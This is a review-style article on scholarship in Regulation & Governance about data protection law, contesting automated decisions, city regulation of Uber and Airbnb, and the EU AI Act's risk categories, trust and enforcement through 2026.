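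Yeung and Bygrave acknowledged that under this arrangement firms may treat the assessment as a box-ticking exercise, and British financial regulators' reliance on banks' internal controls before the 2008 crisis is a bad precedent. The phrase "risk to rights" is also awkward, because risk assessors estimate the likelihood and severity of harms, whereas a fundamental right is a boundary that nobody may cross without strong justification. Yeung and Bygrave resolved this by treating clear violations, such as a smart speaker that continuously records a household to target advertisements, as unlawful from the start. Where a violation is uncertain, safeguards should increase with its likelihood and severity.

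Gellert (2022), in *Comparing definitions of data and information in data protection law*, doubted that the law is based on a sound understanding of what it regulates. He used information theory to challenge the assumption that machine learning is just another way of processing data. According to Ulbricht and Yeung, he argued that data protection law deals with the communication of knowledge, and so with controlling existing data, while machine learning produces new knowledge from those data.

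An insurer might train a model on a million customers' claims and then use it to price a policy for someone new. The new customer can correct a mistake in her own address, but the pattern that raises her premium came from other people's records. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, had already pointed out that most of the GDPR's provisions govern personal data, while lawyers have traditionally seen models as intellectual property. Hallinan and Gellert (2020) found a further problem in how the law uses "information". The concept helps determine both when the GDPR applies and what it regulates, but it has different boundaries in each role.

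Yeung and Bygrave may be right that the principles will survive, and Gellert may also be right that they miss part of the problem. A principle can last fifty years because it is vague, so survival alone does not show that it is wise. How much the principles miss depends largely on how far the duty to build in data protection extends. Yeung and Bygrave cite Emre Bayamlıoğlu's argument that it obliges developers to make their models easier to interpret where this is technically and economically feasible. If courts accept that reading, the GDPR would govern the model as well as the data. The most informative cases would be those in which a company collected all its data lawfully but drew an unfair inference from it. If the authorities could stop the company under the GDPR alone, Gellert's objection would be much weaker.

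Enforcement is a separate difficulty, because a law well designed for the future can still protect few people now. Yeung and Bygrave reported that many data protection authorities were chronically short of staff and money, including Ireland's, which supervises Facebook. Gentile, in *The (In)Effectiveness of EU Data Protection*, wrote that critics had attacked the enforcement of EU data protection rules "not without reason".

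### Rights that depend on knowing

Bayamlıoğlu made his own proposal in an article that Ulbricht and Yeung discuss with the special issue, though the journal printed it later, in October 2022. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are "solely" automated and have legal or similarly serious effects, and it lets people contest them. Lawyers had disputed for years whether the GDPR also gives people a right to an explanation. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, had denied that it does.

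Bayamlıoğlu (2022), in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, avoided that dispute by starting from the right to contest, which he treated as a matter of due process. People need to know enough about how a system reached a decision to challenge it effectively, so the right to contest determines how much transparency the law requires. Part of this transparency comes from notifying people and giving them access to information, and the rest comes from measures that don't rely on the individual, such as interpretable design and institutional oversight. He set out four regulatory options that combine both kinds of measures.

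The word "solely" weakened this right. Krafft and colleagues noted that a marginal human contribution might take a decision outside Article 22. An employer could have someone approve every recommendation without reading it. Applicants would then get none of the individual attention Binns describes and might also lose the right to contest the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap, ruling that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it.

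People under secret surveillance have a worse problem, because they don't know there is anything to contest. Eleni Kosta examined this in *Algorithmic state surveillance* (2022), using the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, where applicants normally have to show that they are victims of a violation. As Ulbricht and Yeung explain, Kosta argued that police and intelligence agencies can use machine learning to create "algorithmic groups" of people who share characteristics the software has picked out. An agency might group people by when they travel and whom they phone, and the membership could change weekly. The members wouldn't know the group existed, so no identifiable victim would come forward.

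The Court has let some people challenge secret surveillance laws without proof that anyone had watched them, if the law could affect them. This helps them challenge the law itself, but it helps much less with challenging a particular classification, which they still can't see. Kosta called for a new way of thinking about agency in human rights law.

Like Krafft and colleagues, she favours institutions that can inspect a system before anyone complains. Krafft and colleagues thought that individuals generally lack the time and expertise to hold algorithms to account, and that some faults are too systemic for one person to detect. Bayamlıoğlu also wanted institutional oversight, but he treated challenges by individuals as the foundation. The disagreement affects where a government should spend its money. To decide, a government could count how many people contest automated decisions, how many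 succeed, and how often a successful challenge leads the organisation to fix the system for everyone else. It could then compare the results with the faults that inspectors find at similar cost.

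## Platforms, the AI Act and trust in regulators, 2022–2026

Most of the proposals in the 2022 special issue assumed a government willing to adopt them and able to enforce them. Other contributors to *Regulation & Governance* studied the politics behind that assumption, first in cities that tried to restrict Uber and then in Brussels, where the European Commission based its AI law on the idea of risk.

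### Cities and platforms

In 2015 New York Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing fleets. Uber campaigned against the plan, partly through its own app, and the city dropped it. But three years later the city council froze most new licences for ride-hailing cars and backed minimum pay for drivers.

Seidl (2022), in *The politics of platform capitalism*, used New York to test a theory of when attempts to regulate platform companies succeed. He used discourse network analysis, which records who says what about a proposal in public and links people and organisations that take the same position, so that coalitions appear as clusters. Seidl found that success depended on who could mobilise a broad coalition, and that the stories people told about the issue affected who joined. For example, a taxi owner worried about the value of his licence and a resident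 worried about traffic can both support a cap on vehicles if the debate is about too many cars.

Seidl also found that platforms have political strengths and vulnerabilities of their own. Uber can message its customers on the morning of a vote, but its drivers are also in daily contact with the voters it needs. His method provides limited evidence of cause. It records public statements, so it misses private lobbying, and a coalition may grow because politicians have already decided to act.

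In *The politics of Uber*, a study of the United States and Europe, Valdez (2022) emphasised the infrastructural power that a platform gains by standing between groups that use it to reach one another. This suggests that a platform should become harder to regulate as more people rely on it. Earlier scholars had usually credited platforms with structural power, which comes from an economy's dependence on private investment, and instrumental power, which comes from lobbying.

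European cities seem to have moved the other way. *Tightening the Regulatory Grip*, by Drapalova and Wegrich (October 2026 issue), used an index to score how strictly 108 of them regulated platforms from 2012 to 2022. It questioned the common picture of Uber and Airbnb as agile firms that manipulate regulation to their advantage, and the tightening in its title refers to how city governments responded. In an earlier paper in another journal, *Platforms' regulatory disruptiveness and local regulatory outcomes in Europe* (2024), Drapalova and Wegrich found that platforms confined to one sector, such as taxis or short lets, were less disruptive to local rules than their reputation suggests.

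An index can compare far more cities than a case study can, but strict rules may be poorly enforced. A city could score highly for requiring owners to register every holiday flat, even if it employed nobody to look for unregistered ones. Rules may also have tightened simply because there were more flats and cars to regulate, in which case the trend is weak evidence about whether platforms lost political influence.

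In *Proactive State Involvement and Institutional Layering in Social Media Regulation*, Yu (2025) examined South Korea, drawing on more than 12 years of direct involvement in state and industry regulation. Yu argued that state-led bodies set up to deal with defamation and social disorder can end up restricting political speech, and presented this as a warning to other democracies that want the state to fight disinformation. "Layering" means adding new rules on top of old ones without removing them. South Korean law can already punish a true statement as defamation unless it serves the public interest, so any new power over false statements would add to that.

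Yu's experience is useful for understanding how officials use their powers, but it also means Yu is judging the system from the inside. A stronger test would compare how often regulators acted against criticism of the government and against criticism of the opposition, before and after a change of president. Yu's article appeared in print in the same issue as Drapalova and Wegrich's, and together they show why researchers who measure how strict rules are should separately measure whether the rules do any good.

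### The AI Act's levels of risk

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022), in *Of Hypothesis and Facts*, describe the proposal as using a four-level scale of risk, and the adopted law keeps that basic structure.

| Level of risk | Main consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A ban | Some kinds of social scoring of citizens |
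| High | Checks before sale and controls afterwards | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Limited | A duty to inform people | A customer service chatbot |
| Minimal | No further duties at this level | A spam filter |

High-risk systems are either AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, or AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. According to *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), a developer must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the law's requirements, and register it in an EU database before selling it. The Act sorts systems mainly by what they are for, whereas under Krafft and colleagues' scheme regulators would judge how far each system might depart from people's expectations.

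Sorting AI systems by purpose works badly for a model that can write code, summarise medical notes and draft a threatening letter. Lawmakers therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models before they adopted the Act. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, explain that the law defines these models by their "significant generality" and ability to perform many distinct tasks. The European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, must work out how to identify the models that pose "systemic risk".

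The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate the models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The journal's two main critiques of the Act predate these powers and deal with the Commission's proposal and the thinking behind it.

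### Risk as a way to build a market

In *European artificial intelligence “trusted throughout the world”*, Paul (2024) argues that two explanations do not fully account for the Commission's choice of risk as its organising idea. The usual one is that regulators have limited resources and should spend them on the worst dangers. The other is that risk procedures help an organisation defend its legitimacy, because officials can show that they followed a reasonable method if something goes wrong. Paul analysed a large set of documents and interviewed experts to reconstruct how the Commission used the idea.

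Paul's own two-step explanation comes from cultural political economy, which studies how shared meanings and economic interests together shape institutions. In the first step, which she calls semiosis, officials give meaning to something uncertain. The term "artificial intelligence" covered technologies from spam filters to autonomous weapons, and dividing it into levels of risk made it something the Commission could regulate. In the second step, structuration, rules and institutions make those divisions last.

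According to Paul, the risk categories helped the Commission build a common European market. The Commission could ban a few uses that raised deep conflicts of values and promise control of the high-risk ones that was, in her words, tight "at least discursively". It could then present European AI as both advanced and trusted around the world. On this account, the Commission used risk analysis to decide what kind of market there would be, as well as to measure dangers in an existing one.

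Other evidence supports part of this argument. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* recounts that the Commission presented its plan as a "light governance structure" that would not raise costs disproportionately. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman found that the Commission disregarded evidence from its own public consultations on several important points, including whether to regulate AI across all sectors or one sector at a time. This finding counts against the view that the Act was a straightforward attempt to match rules to known dangers, but it doesn't show that the Commission ignored the evidence for the sake of the market.

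The main rival explanation is that the Commission cared about rights. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation* describes a "rights-driven" model that aims to constrain large technology companies and empower users and smaller firms. A defender of this view could reasonably reply to Paul that even officials who cared only about rights would have had to write about trade, in documents much like the ones Paul read. The EU has no general power to pass laws on fundamental rights, so the Commission based most of the AI Act on its power to harmonise rules for the internal market.

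Interviews can partly solve this problem, but officials may describe their motives in whatever terms their institution prefers. Decisions where the two aims conflict would be more informative, such as the exceptions that let police use live facial recognition in public for certain serious crimes. These exceptions weaken rights, but they probably mainly benefit police forces, not software companies, so neither explanation accounts for them well. Paul's argument also doesn't require officials to have been insincere, since they could have believed in rights and still found risk categories a convenient way to sell AI.

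Her argument has become more relevant since the Commission's new powers began in August 2026, because the Commission wants a competitive European market and can now keep a model out of it. If competitiveness guides enforcement, the Commission would be expected to treat European developers more gently than American or Chinese ones for similar breaches. Researchers can check this once there are enough cases.

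### Trustworthy or merely acceptable

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) examined the promise of trust in the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which the EU's Council and Parliament were still negotiating. They limited their analysis to public services, where people often can't choose another provider. The journal published their article, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, online in February 2023 and in print in the first issue of 2024.

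The Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it more. Its proposal tied the trustworthiness of high-risk systems to a conformity assessment before sale, and required any remaining risks to be "acceptable". Laux and colleagues argue that this conflates acceptability, which is a judgement someone makes about a risk, with trustworthiness, which an institution has to keep earning through controls, communication and accountability. For example, a benefits office could buy software that passed every test and then ignore the people who reported its mistakes.

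Laux and colleagues also objected to who would judge whether a system's risks were acceptable. Developers of many high-risk systems could choose between checking their own work and paying an outside assessor. The proposed AI Act defined roles for providers, distributors and users, but "user" meant the organisation running the system. People affected by the system, such as someone whose benefit it stopped, had no defined role. Laux and colleagues call this approach largely paternalistic because experts decide which risks everyone else should accept.

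Research on risk gave them another reason for doubt. People who trust an institution tend to accept the risks it manages, but it isn't clear which comes first. If trust comes first, people must trust the AI Act before it can reassure them about AI. If acceptance comes first, trust will depend on how the systems perform and what people think of AI generally, and the public may see the risks quite differently from the experts.

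To find out what affects trust, Laux and colleagues searched two research databases in April 2022 and found 541 distinct papers. They screened these down to 71, of which 38 were mainly normative and 33 mainly empirical. Only nine of the empirical papers tried to explain citizens' trust in public institutions, or trust that institutions might strengthen.

The nine studies had mixed findings. In one, people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from humans, including experts, when forecasting world events and reoffending. In another, Americans trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to take a case to an algorithmic court, even though they expected it to be quicker and cheaper. People in Japan trusted a government chatbot less on parental support than on sorting waste. A survey of Chinese citizens who had just used a tax helpline robot called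 Tax Baby found no significant link between using it and trusting the government.

Laux and colleagues stress that none of the empirical studies had EU citizens as participants. This seems slightly overstated, since one of the nine studies reported British research from 2016, when the United Kingdom was still in the EU. They are right, though, that the Commission had very little evidence about how Europeans would respond to its law.

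The most consistent finding was that people trust AI more when they hear that a human is involved. Laux and colleagues warn that this assurance may work even if the human has little or no effect on the decision. Trust can fall when an institution becomes more open. When Britain required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, public mistrust of scientists seemed to grow.

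They put more hope in independent assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, but warned that these could come to serve the industry. Notified bodies charge fees, and the proposal seemed to let developers choose which one to use. An assessor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, particularly if a few large developers provide most of its work.

Ho and Caals reply to this critique, using the text that Parliament approved in 2024. In their reading, the Act uses acceptable risk as one means of building an environment in which people can reasonably rely on AI without investigating every system themselves. They don't think it equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Patients can't audit diagnostic software, but they can look for the CE mark, which indicates that a product conforms to EU rules, and rely on regulators to make sure that products with the mark do conform.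 Ho and Caals call such signs "proxies of trustworthiness".

The law's continuing duties are the best support for their reply. Developers must run risk management as "a continuous iterative process", with regular reviews, for as long as a high-risk system is in use. The 2021 proposal contained nearly the same words, so Laux and colleagues were too quick to treat the pre-sale assessment as a one-time approval. The adopted law also lets people complain to a national authority and, for many high-risk systems, gives them a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them. This partly answers the objection that people had no role.

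The reply is weaker on who decides whether a risk is acceptable. The adopted law requires remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who judges it, and in practice the developer usually does so first. Laux and colleagues' worry about notified bodies also applies to the CE mark discussed by Ho and Caals, because the mark is a proxy whose reliability depends on the people who check it. The problem is different for general-purpose models, because the Commission supervises them itself and doesn't depend on an assessor hired by the developer.

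The two sides also differ over whether law can create trust at all. *Regulating for trust* (Tamò‐Larrieux, Guitton and colleagues, 2024) examines which influences on people's trust in automated systems a law can change. A legislature can forbid a hospital to use AI for certain tasks, for instance, but it has much less control over a patient's general attitude to machines. The public could therefore go on distrusting AI even if the Act made it considerably safer.

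### Trust, enforcement and AI in the 2026 volume

The July 2026 issue opened with a collection on regulation and trust, and one of its articles again studied an EU country. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Versluis, Spendzharova and Feltkamp 2025), published online the year before, examined what kind of regulation people prefer when nobody knows how AI will develop. People facing uncertainty often filter information to fit what they already believe. The article focused on two mental shortcuts, trust and affect (a quick feeling that something is good or bad). Both are likely to influence how people judge new scientific information about AI.

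Laux and colleagues note that Dutch authorities used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods, which led to widespread criticism and the end of the programme. Dutch people who dislike government AI may therefore be reacting to experience as well as feeling. To separate the two, researchers could give the same new evidence about a system to people with different levels of trust and see whether it changed their views by different amounts. If their views changed very little, publishing more technical information would be a poor way for a regulator to win support.

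In the October 2026 issue, *Governing Without Enforcing*, by Carlos García-Llorente and Ignacio Olmeda, is about what they call the "capacity–justiciability gap" in protecting rights from AI. Capacity is a state's ability to govern, including its staff, money and expertise. A right is justiciable if a person can take it to court. A country might have a well-funded AI agency but give a rejected job applicant no legal claim against an employer that used AI software. Another might grant strong legal rights but have courts that take six years to hear a case.

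This distinction matters when comparing countries' AI policies, because strategies and agencies are much easier to count than successful claims. It also complicates the choice between individual rights and institutional oversight that Bayamlıoğlu and Krafft et al. raised, because a government that builds up its inspectorate may improve its capacity without giving anyone a right they can use.

These are two of only three articles in the 2026 volume that name AI in their titles. The third, by Bartłomiej Kucharzyk and colleagues, is about copyright and whether a machine can be an author. The three make up about 2 per cent of the 139 articles that EconPapers, an online index, lists in the volume's four issues, excluding book reviews. The count understates the journal's interest in digital technology. The January issue opened with a group of articles on digital governance in China, including one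 on police use of cloud computing. The October issue included articles on cloud providers and China's credit systems, as well as the platform studies.

None of the 139 titles mentions catastrophic risk or frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems). The earlier articles by Laux, Paul, Tamò-Larrieux and their colleagues focus on trust, public services and the European market. The journal's slow schedule may partly explain the absence of these topics, since the Commission had held its powers over general-purpose models for less than three months when the October issue came out.
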